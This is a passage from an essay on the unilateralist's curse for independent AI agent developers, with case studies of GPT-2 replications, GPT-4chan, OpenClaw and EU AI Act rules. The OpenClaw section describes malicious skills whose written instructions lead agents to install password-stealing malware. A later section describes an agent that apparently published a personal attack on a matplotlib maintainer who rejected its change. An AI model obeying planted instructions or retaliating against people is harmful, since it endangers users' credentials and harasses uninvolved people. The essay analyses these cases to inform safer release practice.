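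*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online post, works out what perfectly rational people would do without talking to each other. In its example, 15 people can each publish a paper, and each has an impression of it that is right 75% of the time. Good and harmful papers are equally common, and publishing a harmful one is as bad as withholding a good one. If everyone follows their own impression, a harmful paper almost always gets published. But a rational person with a favourable impression knows that her choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent. If they are following their impressions, their silence means 14 unfavourable impressions against her one, so she stays silent too. Yet if everyone reasons this way and stays silent regardless, she can learn nothing from their silence and should follow her own impression after all.

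In this example, the solution is for each person with a favourable impression to publish only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time instead of 99%, but a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Even perfectly rational developers therefore have a good reason to consult each other.

Real people discount their own estimates too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) includes results from a bidding experiment by Holt and Sherman. In a version designed to produce the winner's curse, people bid 3.78 on average when the rational bid was about 3. In a version with no curse, they bid 2.03 when the rational bid was about 2, so they were not simply bad at bidding. The post on rational unilateralists cites a study in which companies bidding in federal auctions behaved much more rationally. But companies that bid repeatedly can learn from their losses,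 while a hobbyist may release only one powerful agent and never hear about the harm it does.

The remaining way is to let a group or institution decide what to do, without having to agree with it. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide would remove the curse, because tall people are no more optimistic than others. More practically, people can follow existing laws or customs that discourage acting alone. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers that might help someone make biological weapons. People can also set up a new procedure, such as a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974. They paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on guidelines.

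If people can't communicate, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining the vote and acting only if most people would be in favour. The developer can do this without knowing who the others are. She will probably overestimate how many agree with her, but the exercise still helps if she knows she is more enthusiastic than most. Deciding who should have a vote is harder. A vote among people able to build the agent would be skewed, because some of those who thought it a bad idea never learned how. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether to include everyone affected, but if the agent writes to strangers, it seems right to include them.

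The table shows what these methods achieve with five developers under the assumptions of Bostrom and colleagues.

| How the developers decide | Chance of release if V is −1 | Chance of release if V is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| One arbitrary developer decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each uses the best threshold, about 1.1 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
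| All pool their evidence | 1% | 99% |

Caution makes a beneficial release less likely, but with the threshold, the vote or the pooled evidence, this loss is small compared with the reduction in harmful releases.

### Would conformity have prevented progress?

Much of what people now regard as progress began when somebody defied nearly everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their principle might not have made the world better off if everyone had always followed it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

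They have several replies. People may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. Past scholars may also have been much too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of boldness. Or humanity may just have been lucky. Inventors and dissenters were in effect making one big bet on science and innovation, and a single bet can pay off even if it was unwise. If that is what happened, developers today have no reason to expect the luck to continue. If past scholars were too deferential, developers who are still too timid should perhaps be bolder, but that doesn't apply to people who publish an agent on the day they finish it.

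A harder case is that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against Ellsberg. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to see the papers. One can usually find a group that would vote the desired way, so there needs to be a good reason for including outsiders. In Ellsberg's case there is one, because officials were keeping information from the people on whose behalf they were fighting the war. A developer who wants to reveal that a company is hiding a dangerous flaw can use the same argument. The argument is less helpful to a developer who wants to publish an agent, because the outsiders affected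 include everyone the agent might defraud or pester.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, such as loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of thinking of anything better, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Its examples of people who acted alone and did good include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Petrov is an odd choice, because he refrained from setting off something irreversible. The post also makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology because, it argues, people there already understand the dangers.

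The post is probably right about most of life, but few of these restraints apply to independent developers. Nobody has to approve their work, they rarely expect punishment, and publishing can bring them attention and praise. People probably also understand the dangers of self-improving agents less well than those of weapons. Several commenters thought that newer technology lets one person do more irreversible damage, though another replied that people in every age have thought this about their own time.

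The mathematics assumes that developers make independent errors, but they read the same forums and may even ask the same chatbot whether their agent is safe. One commenter pointed out that a majority means little if everybody in it got their opinion from the same guru. If five developers all make exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful release is the same as for one developer, 16% rather than 58%. A developer who imagines twenty independent judges may therefore be discounting her estimate too much.

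But shared errors also make consultation less effective. If half the variance in each developer's error is common to all five, the chance that somebody releases the harmful design falls to 41%, while the chance that a majority votes for it rises from 3% to 11%. A developer should therefore look for advice outside her usual circle.

### When society manages the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society often manages the problem without anyone doing the calculation. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development, because many later tests will check for them. Market economies even benefit from entrepreneurs who overestimate their chances, since a few of them are right.

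Armstrong makes three exceptions. Societies prepare badly for tail risks (unlikely events that would be extremely harmful). Some areas have weak regulation, as pollution did in the 1920s, when companies began adding lead to petrol. And new technologies often have no rules at all. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would belong in all three categories.

He also thinks small companies need to worry less about the curse than large ones, because regulators are more likely to be able to remove a small company's product later. This reasoning doesn't excuse hobbyists who publish agents, because no regulator can recall the copies. The comparison with drugs also fails, because a published agent goes straight to its users without the years of tests that a new molecule goes through before patients take it. This matters little for a note-taking script, whose author can safely ignore the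 curse.

### The physicists who tried to keep a secret

In 1939 physicists faced a real decision of this kind. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee with no job, had worried for years that somebody might use a nuclear chain reaction to build a bomb. Scientists then discovered that uranium atoms can split. If a splitting atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons might split other atoms, and so on. Szilard wanted to keep any evidence of this from the Nazis, as Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret*. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested secrecy to him.

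In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris could do the experiment. In his reminiscences, part of *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls telling Joliot that nothing should be published if uranium released neutrons and a chain reaction might be possible. The letter, in the correspondence of Joliot and Szilard, was vaguer. He wrote that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results, had not decided, and would send a cable if they reached a decision. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

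The Columbia physicists had made the same discovery. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to delay their work. Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but with printing delayed and the manuscripts shared only with cooperating laboratories. Leading physicists in Britain supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

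Joliot cabled that he would publish, and the Columbia group gave up on secrecy. In April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons, which led scientists to alert officials in Britain and Germany. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, states that Joliot refused, apparently because one letter had appeared in print. But Joliot wrote to Szilard that month that he supported an agreement in principle, as long as it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. He had identified the main difficulty, which was that any one of these laboratories could have ended the secrecy by publishing.

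The French were not purely altruistic, so the case does not fit the model exactly. They worried that others would get the credit and that they would lose funding for work on nuclear power. They also thought laboratories everywhere were studying the question, when only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. An inaccurate news release had led them to think the most important facts were already public in America. A developer who is sure someone else is about to publish the same agent could easily be making the same mistake.

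Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had also noticed the release of neutrons. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody, then told colleagues after war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

A critic of conformity could object that Szilard was the maverick in this story, since Fermi, Bohr and the French all thought a bomb unlikely or far off. But Szilard withheld his own work and asked others to withhold theirs, rather than imposing his judgement on anybody.

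Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but kept it secret when George Pegram, a respected senior physicist at Columbia, asked him too. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon would not work and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never had enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

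That summer another physicist, Gregory Breit, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before publishing them, without any government involvement. By then France was collapsing, so the danger was much easier to see. Breit also had a position on the National Research Council, while the French had taken Szilard's first letter for a purely personal venture. An independent developer who asks strangers to hold back their agents will probably struggle to be taken seriously, as Szilard did.

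### How well researchers foresee harm

The developers in the model have no bias, but real developers probably tend towards optimism. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities about the unintended consequences of their work. All 20 thought it important to consider these consequences, and 18 had already seen some after testing or deploying a system. Yet none looked for them unless a grant application, ethics form or conference required it. Ten said they did not spend enough time on the question, and four said they spent none.

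Many of the researchers took their good intentions as a sign that their work would do little harm. One said it made no sense to worry about negative consequences because the research was meant to reduce an existing problem. Others thought nobody would bother to misuse their work, but could not say at what stage it would need more thought. One team put a demonstration online without expecting many people to try it, and received more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Some researchers relied on their university's ethics board to notice problems, although American rules exclude effects on society as a whole from these boards' reviews.

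A shared bias can make the curse much worse. If each of five developers overestimates the value of a release by half a unit, on top of their random errors, the chance that at least one of them releases the harmful design rises from 58% to 84%. The chance that a majority votes for it rises from 3% to 17%. A vote among enthusiasts would therefore help, but it would not remove the bias.

The study by Do and colleagues is small and relies on what academics said about themselves. It didn't interview anyone as a hobbyist, and some hobbyists may be more careful. But even within a university, working alone made it harder to foresee problems. Junior researchers who worked mostly alone had few people to ask and depended on their advisers to notice problems. One student's adviser had rejected an idea because it could have harmful uses. A developer with no adviser would have to think of those uses and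 reject the idea without help.

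## What happened when individual developers faced this decision?

In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with no adviser, asked strangers for advice. He announced that he had copied a language model whose full version OpenAI was withholding, and that he would publish the copy unless somebody gave him a good reason not to. A week later he decided not to publish it. Other developers in a similar position consulted nobody, sought advice about something else, or heard from experts only after thousands of people had their software.

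### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI had presented the model, GPT-2, that February. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening in coherent paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI therefore chose a staged release, publishing weaker versions first and watching for harm before publishing stronger ones. It released the smallest version immediately and kept the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, private.

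Leahy had taught himself machine learning in his free time. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) mentions about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him the computing power for free, worth about $43,000 by his estimate. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews, gives a likely reason. Programmers have to tailor the code for training a large model to particular hardware, so Google stood to gain if people built such models on its chips.

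Leahy told Shevlane that he had thought OpenAI's secrecy was corporate greed. The secrecy also made the project more attractive to him, because it was "much cooler to do something scary". A company that publicizes its decision to withhold a model may therefore encourage some people to copy it.

On 6 June Leahy published a long essay defending his plan to release his model on 1 July and inviting readers to change his mind. He wrote to OpenAI at the same time. He therefore asked for advice before the most important step, releasing the largest model, but after he had published his training code and two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released by then.

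The next day, Leahy had a video call with Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, and some of the researchers behind GPT-2. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than the company had published, citing examples such as Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy was more worried about the harms but still inclined to release the model.

Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does theoretical research on how to build superintelligent AI safely and which Leahy greatly admired. Shlegeris said that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that some later system would be truly dangerous, and by then researchers needed to be in the habit of letting one another take time over a release. OpenAI was trying to start that habit, and a student who overrode OpenAI's decision would help end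 it. Leahy agreed completely. He did not want to become the famous first case of somebody who refused to cooperate, and on 13 June he announced that he would keep the model private.

His reason was not that the model was dangerous, and he still stood by most of his original essay. A weakness of the argument from good habits is that it can justify deferring to any company that calls its secrecy a precaution, including one that is only protecting its profits, which is what Leahy had originally suspected. The argument is more persuasive when the company explains its worries and says when it will reconsider.

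Leahy's model also turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, so he had little to withhold. On a standard test of text prediction, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and Leahy's model scored 43.79. On another, the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. In his *Addendum* (2019), Leahy admitted to several beginner's mistakes, such as letting test data mix with training data, and to acting rashly once he realised what he might have. He thought the model was probably less dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2, which anybody could already download.

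Flattering attention from important people may have influenced Leahy's decision, but an hour of it from OpenAI did not change his mind. Some readers concluded that the attention had won him over and that the decision was purely symbolic. The model did have some value, though. Leahy thought that somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better one. Rowan Zellers, who had led the work on a similar model called Grover, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data, time and money.

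Leahy could have written to OpenAI privately and waited, which would have been more considerate and would not have advertised that one student could do the work. But Shlegeris has confirmed he would not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement, so a private approach might have left Leahy with only the arguments that had failed to convince him.

In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a working copy of GPT-2. Neither had worked on language models before. On most measures their model was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the next-largest version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000, which Google again provided. They started from the code for Grover. Zellers's team had at first held back Grover's largest version, partly because colleagues were worried about it, but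 had published everything needed to train such a model.

The students wrote to GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions and got no answer. They did not discuss the release with OpenAI's policy staff. According to Gokaslan, the Google team asked only that they publish quietly, because it did not want another commotion like the one over Leahy. If this one student's recollection is accurate, the outside organisation with the most power over the project used that power to avoid bad publicity. Google could have prevented either copy by asking for a release plan before it lent the chips.

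Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing their copy of GPT-2. Language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them, and many other people could make the same copy anyway. The second reason, the replaceability argument, was only half right, because other people could release the model but were not doing so. OpenAI reported that month that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-sized version. One pair then made the decision for everyone, as happens under the unilateralist's curse, whether or not the release did any harm.

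A team at the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. It consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from many organisations, but again not OpenAI's policy staff. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. It presented the release as the last step of its original plan, while one of its employees told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision, and both could be true. In a survey OpenAI reported with the release, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI also said it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

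Leahy may not have prevented any harm, since his model was weak and a better one was public ten weeks later. OpenAI's caution may still have been reasonable, because the company had to decide before it could see how people used the smaller versions. By 2024, anyone could train a model of this class for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). As Shlegeris argued, the episode mattered more as practice for later releases.

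Leahy soon took a different side. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao, as a chat group for people who wanted to make an open copy of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. He told VentureBeat that it began as "something of a joke". Its members, mostly programmers and hobbyists, published a series of models, including GPT-J in 2021.

EleutherAI defended this on safety grounds, arguing that researchers without much money need large models to study their dangers. It also believed that nearly all the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI's paper showed how simple the model was to build, because rich organisations could then build their own. It added that it would not publish a model of unprecedented size, since nobody could know what such a system might do. These are serious arguments about consequences, but they do not address the argument that had persuaded Leahy,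 which was about respecting another developer's wish to go slowly. By 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he was campaigning against the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained GPT-J further on more than three million discussion threads from /pol/, a board on the anonymous website 4chan where many users post racist and antisemitic abuse. He then had bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, post on the same board as if they were people. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days. Vee (2022) recounts in *Automated Trolling* that when users worked out what was happening, Kilcher adjusted the bots and had them post again.

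On 3 June he revealed all this in a video and published the model, the code to run it on a server, and a website where anyone could try it. He did not publish the code that made the posts. The documentation warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech and strongly recommended not deploying it without strict limits.

Kilcher did contact an outside body before the release, Hugging Face, the company that hosted the model. It was building a feature to restrict who could download the model, but had not finished. Andrey Kurenkov's article in The Gradient (2022), the fullest account of the affair, quotes an employee who thought in hindsight that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. He might have refused, but the request would have been a small one, since the company put a first version of the feature online within days of the video.

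Kilcher seems to have asked Hugging Face only about hosting the model, not about running the bots. KCramer opened a public discussion on the model's page, *Decision to Post*, by asking why Kilcher had let the model loose unfiltered. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, replied that the company would probably have tried to discourage the experiment if Kilcher had asked. The bots' posts were already online by the time of the video, and no answer about downloads could have affected the people who had read them.

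Delangue's company at first kept the model available but disabled the box that let visitors try it on the page. He said the model could help researchers understand the darker parts of the internet. He and Kilcher both said it had beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. Kurenkov found this claim misleading because all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test. A model that has lost some popular misconceptions will score a little closer to chance without having become more honest.

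After more criticism, Hugging Face restricted access to the model, then removed it. By then, people had downloaded it over 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

The most prominent critic was Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, who argued that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed people, many of them teenagers, to AI-generated abuse without their knowledge. She wanted researchers to register, describe their project and sign an agreement before downloading the model, as they already do for some medical data, but she did not object to training it.

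Kilcher challenged her to name one concrete harm the model had caused that existing models, or a list of swear words, could not have caused. He was appealing to marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The question is reasonable for the downloadable model, since GPT-J and the collection of 4chan posts were both public and a competent programmer could have repeated the work. But Kilcher's release saved that programmer the work and let people who couldn't have trained the model use it. Kurenkov compared the demand for proof to publishing a kit for making malware and declaring it harmless a few days later because nobody had reported an attack.

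The question is an even weaker defence of the bots. Kilcher called the project a prank and said that users of /pol/ expect both bots and foul language. That may well be true of most users, but the posts still reached people who had not agreed to take part, and one commenter thought they might have pushed somebody further into extremism.

On 21 June, Liang and Reich (2022), both professors at Stanford University, circulated a statement that Kilcher's actions deserved censure. By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including the heads of research groups at several large companies. Liang and Reich allowed that there might be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, but condemned his decision to deploy it deceptively. They also acknowledged that AI researchers had no shared norms for developing and deploying such models. Kilcher could fairly have complained that the signatories were condemning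 him under a norm their field had not yet set, but posing as a person to strangers already broke an older norm against deception.

It is impossible to tell whether earlier advice would have stopped him. Kurenkov read the project's public chat channel and found that participants had expected the negative reaction to some extent but had not discussed possible harms in writing, though they may have done so in voice calls. Leahy had asked people to change his mind, and advice works much better on someone who has done that.

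### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

GPT-2 and GPT-4chan only produced text unless someone connected them to other software. In March 2023, Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a scaffold that let OpenAI's GPT-4 pursue a goal by setting its own subtasks and searching the web. It became very popular within weeks. An anonymous user gave one copy, ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity, but it only looked up weapons and posted on Twitter. Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops and rarely finished anything difficult. The models' weakness probably protected the public more than any decision about Auto-GPT's release did, and that protection had largely disappeared by the time the next well-known hobby agent came out.

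That agent was OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger first released as Clawdbot. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he changed the name in late January 2026 because the AI company Anthropic asked him to. It became Moltbot and then OpenClaw within days. By then the project was growing quickly. Adversa AI, a security company, reports that the number of copies reachable from the public internet rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw Security Crisis Deepens* (2026), a news page that compiles other people's figures, lists 12 million downloads by May.

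The outside advice that researchers describe came after release, as reports of security flaws. Most of the published findings come from companies that sell protection against such flaws, so the technical details deserve more trust than the wording used to describe them. Tenable, one of these companies, distinguishes between mistakes in the code, malicious add-ons and careless configuration by users. The distinction matters because a different person was best placed to prevent each problem.

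Steinberger was responsible for the code. The worst flaw was that OpenClaw's control page trusted an address supplied in a link. One click on a malicious link could send the user's access token to an attacker, who could then run commands on the user's computer. Setting the agent to accept connections only from its own machine did not prevent this, because the attack went through the user's browser. OX Security also found that the program stored passwords and access keys as plain text, and kept backup copies when a user deleted them.

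The malicious add-ons are called skills, which are packages of instructions, often with some code, that teach an agent a new task. Users can download skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Attackers uploaded skills that posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency, with instructions telling the user or the agent to first install software that stole passwords and the keys to digital wallets. Agents that follow written instructions are easy to attack this way, because an attacker only has to write the instructions. The Verge Today's *Openclaw ai skill clawhub extensions security nightmare* describes one of the most popular skills, for using Twitter, whose instructions contained a link that led to this kind of malware.

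Published counts of malicious skills vary. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported more than 230 for the six days to 1 February. CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) later reported 1,184 and cited audits that found malicious code in about one package in twelve. ClawSpiral's figures, 820 skills and a fifth of the registry, are probably older than they look, because they imply a registry of about 4,100 skills when CyberDesserts had already counted more than 13,700. By any of these counts, a user who installed a dozen skills at random would have had a good chance of getting a malicious one.

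Users caused some of the trouble by leaving their control pages open to the internet. Estimates range from about 63,000 to more than 135,000 users. It is hard to blame them, since many were not technical people and a developer can choose default settings that are difficult to get wrong.

Steinberger fixed the worst flaws quickly. Securonix dates the corrected version to 30 January, days after the first wave of publicity, but cites an analysis that found 78% of the exposed copies were still running older versions.

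ClawHub was different because Steinberger's project ran the registry, so he could change its rules for everyone at once. The registry began requiring uploaders to have a GitHub account at least a week old. Adversa AI calls this minimal vetting, and an attacker can satisfy the rule by waiting a week. Paubox, a secure email company, writes that a researcher named McCarty contacted the project several times about malicious skills, and that Steinberger reportedly said he was too busy to deal with the problem.

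That remark is second-hand but easy to believe. Hundreds of contributors were sending him changes, and scammers were taking advantage of the new names. OX Security found a Telegram group of about 60,000 people that falsely claimed to be the official community and promoted cryptocurrency scams. No volunteer could read thousands of skills in the evenings, but he could have closed the registry to new uploads until somebody had time to check them. Closing it would have taken a few minutes, though it would have annoyed many people.

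In the talk mentioned earlier, Steinberger places more responsibility on users, whom he expects to understand what authority their agents have. That is a fair expectation of someone who knows how such programs work. It is harder to accept for someone who followed an installation video, and it does not address people who never installed an agent but may be affected by one.

The OpenClaw case doesn't show whether consultation before release would have helped. A competent reviewer would probably have noticed the plain-text passwords, but in November 2025 the program was one of thousands of weekend projects, and a reviewer would have had no reason to pick it. A better time to consult was probably January, when Steinberger could see the number of users rising fast. The amount of harm is also uncertain, because counts of exposed computers and malicious skills measure opportunities for theft and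 give little indication of how many people lost money.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent that apparently ran on OpenClaw submitted a change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post personally attacking Shambaugh, who had not chosen to use it.

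Most of the responsibility belongs to whoever ran the agent. That person gave it its instructions and the means to publish, set it to work on a project run by strangers, and could have read anything it wrote before it went online. If the operator asked for the attack, they used the agent to harass Shambaugh. Even if nobody asked for it, the operator was negligent, like someone who lets a dog loose in a playground without knowing how it behaves around children.

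The tool's author did none of these things. He didn't know the operator or choose the target, and he couldn't have switched the agent off. But he did control the design, and the question for him is whether an agent should be able to publish text about a named person without its owner's approval. Requiring approval by default would add little burden and would prevent accidental attacks, because people who don't want to attack anyone have little reason to remove the step. It wouldn't stop an operator who wanted the post. On Wolf and colleagues' account of responsibility for software, an author who leaves out such a precaution shares responsibility for foreseeable harm, and a public quarrel with a stranger is foreseeable if an agent can both argue and publish. An operator who deliberately switches the precaution off takes over most of the author's share.

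Operators can also stay anonymous, and victims and others may then blame the author because he is the only person they can find. That's understandable, and it is a good reason for authors to build in a way to contact an agent's operator, but it does not make the author guilty of what the operator did.

Language models learn from many human quarrels and can imitate them without any grievance, so the agent may not have resented the rejection even if its post read that way. A single incident also can't show how often agents behave like this. This one attracted attention because it was new and its target was a respected volunteer. Most people an agent annoys will have no audience and may not realise they are dealing with an agent.

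### When the developers asked

Leahy is the only one of these developers whose conversations are known to have changed a release. He asked for advice before sharing the full model with anyone, named a date, and said what would change his mind. When the first adviser did not settle the question, he consulted a second. If he had uploaded the model on 6 June and invited comments afterwards, Shlegeris's argument would have come too late to affect the release.

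In the other cases, the developers contacted the right people but did not consult them about the release. The students in August asked OpenAI's researchers how to build the model, and Kilcher asked Hugging Face how to distribute his. People who are asked a technical question usually just answer it, if they reply at all. To get advice on the release, a developer has to say plainly that he has not decided whether to publish and wants to hear reasons against it.

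With OpenClaw, the best time to consult outsiders was less obvious, because the danger grew with the number of users. A developer in that position could decide in advance what would make them stop and consult again, such as a thousand installations, a first report of theft, or a new ability like publishing under the agent's own name. They would need to choose these points early, because they may not have time once the project is famous.

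These cases are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often independent developers behave well. They became famous because something went wrong or somebody sought publicity. A developer who shows an agent to a friend, hears a good objection and deletes the agent leaves no public record. The groups that copied GPT-2 and told OpenAI in confidence are known mostly from a count in a blog post. Also missing from the record are the thousands of people who have released agents without asking anybody and without doing noticeable harm.

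## Do laws or professional codes require an outside review?

No rule required Leahy to ask for advice about his copy of GPT-2, and most independent developers are still in that position. Suppose that Claire in Lyon and Walter in Fresno each build an agent on a company's open-weight model, publish it for free and earn nothing from it. The agent rewrites its own scaffold and retrains its own weights. The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York almost certainly don't require either developer to show it to anyone before release. Both can still be liable for harm it does, and the professional codes set a higher standard than the AI laws do.

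### Exclusions in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has separate rules for AI systems, such as complete agents, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Claire has to check both sets of rules because she is publishing a system that contains a model she has modified.

The Act's exclusion for personal use, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers only "deployers", the people who use a system, when their use is purely personal and non-professional. If Claire has the agent sort her own email, she has no obligations under the Act. The exclusion doesn't cover her as a publisher, because publishing the agent can make her a "provider", even if she gives it away.

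The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, so Claire can let her agent rewrite itself at home for a year. This exclusion ends at release and doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so she can't rely on it if she tests the agent by letting it write to strangers. A separate exclusion for systems made and used solely for scientific research doesn't fit an agent that people install to manage their appointments.

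Free and open-source systems are exempt too, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by another law firm, calls this exception surprisingly limited. It doesn't cover prohibited systems, high-risk systems (such as those for choosing job applicants) or systems subject to the Act's transparency rules. A general assistant probably isn't high-risk, but the transparency rules are a problem for Claire. If a system is meant to interact directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The open-source exemption therefore ends roughly when an agent starts writing to strangers. A disclosure at the bottom of each email might be enough to comply, and no outside body has to approve it.

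Claire's better defence is that she isn't running a business. The Act defines placing something on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A hobbyist who earns nothing probably isn't engaged in one. But the Act also covers people who "put into service" a system, and its definition of that phrase doesn't mention commerce. For models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list uploading to a public repository as an example of placing on the market, though a footnote treats models that non-commercial groups trained only for research as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Walter faces the same questions if he supplies his agent in Europe, since the Act applies wherever the provider lives.

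The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, kept all these exclusions. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools made for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the tools lack reasonable safeguards. Open-source tools are not exempt, though under the regulation's preamble the method of release affects which corrections are reasonable. Anyone who places a deepfake tool on the European market will need a filter for such images or another adequate safeguard.

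Even for high-risk systems, the EU AI Act mostly requires providers to do their own assessments. For example, the provider of a tool that screens job applicants assesses it without an outside body. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, can require an outside assessment. Some systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, also need one.

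### Training thresholds and a hobbyist's run

The rules for models depend mainly on how much computation went into training, measured in single steps of arithmetic called floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source providers can skip most of the documentation, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

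The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, including with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-source models. None of them requires the provider to wait for permission before release.

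A developer who modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the developer can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

A common rule of thumb shows how far Claire is from this limit. Training takes about

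$$C \approx 6PD$$

operations, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Suppose the original model has 8 billion parameters and the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and a third of it is 2.4 × 10²³. If Claire trains the model further on 50 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred books, she uses 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the limit. The table gives the time each amount would take on a home graphics card that does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

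| Computation (FLOP) | What it means under the EU rules | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | Nothing: this is Claire's run | About 7 hours |
| 10²³ | The model counts as general-purpose | 32 years |
| 2.4 × 10²³ | Claire becomes the provider of her modified version | 76 years |
| 10²⁵ | The Act presumes systemic risk | 3,200 years |

An agent that retrains itself this way every night would need about 274 years to reach the limit for modifiers. Computation used to produce artificial training examples also counts toward the limit, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, so an agent that writes its own examples would reach it sooner. If this made each night's total ten times larger, the agent would still need about 27 years.

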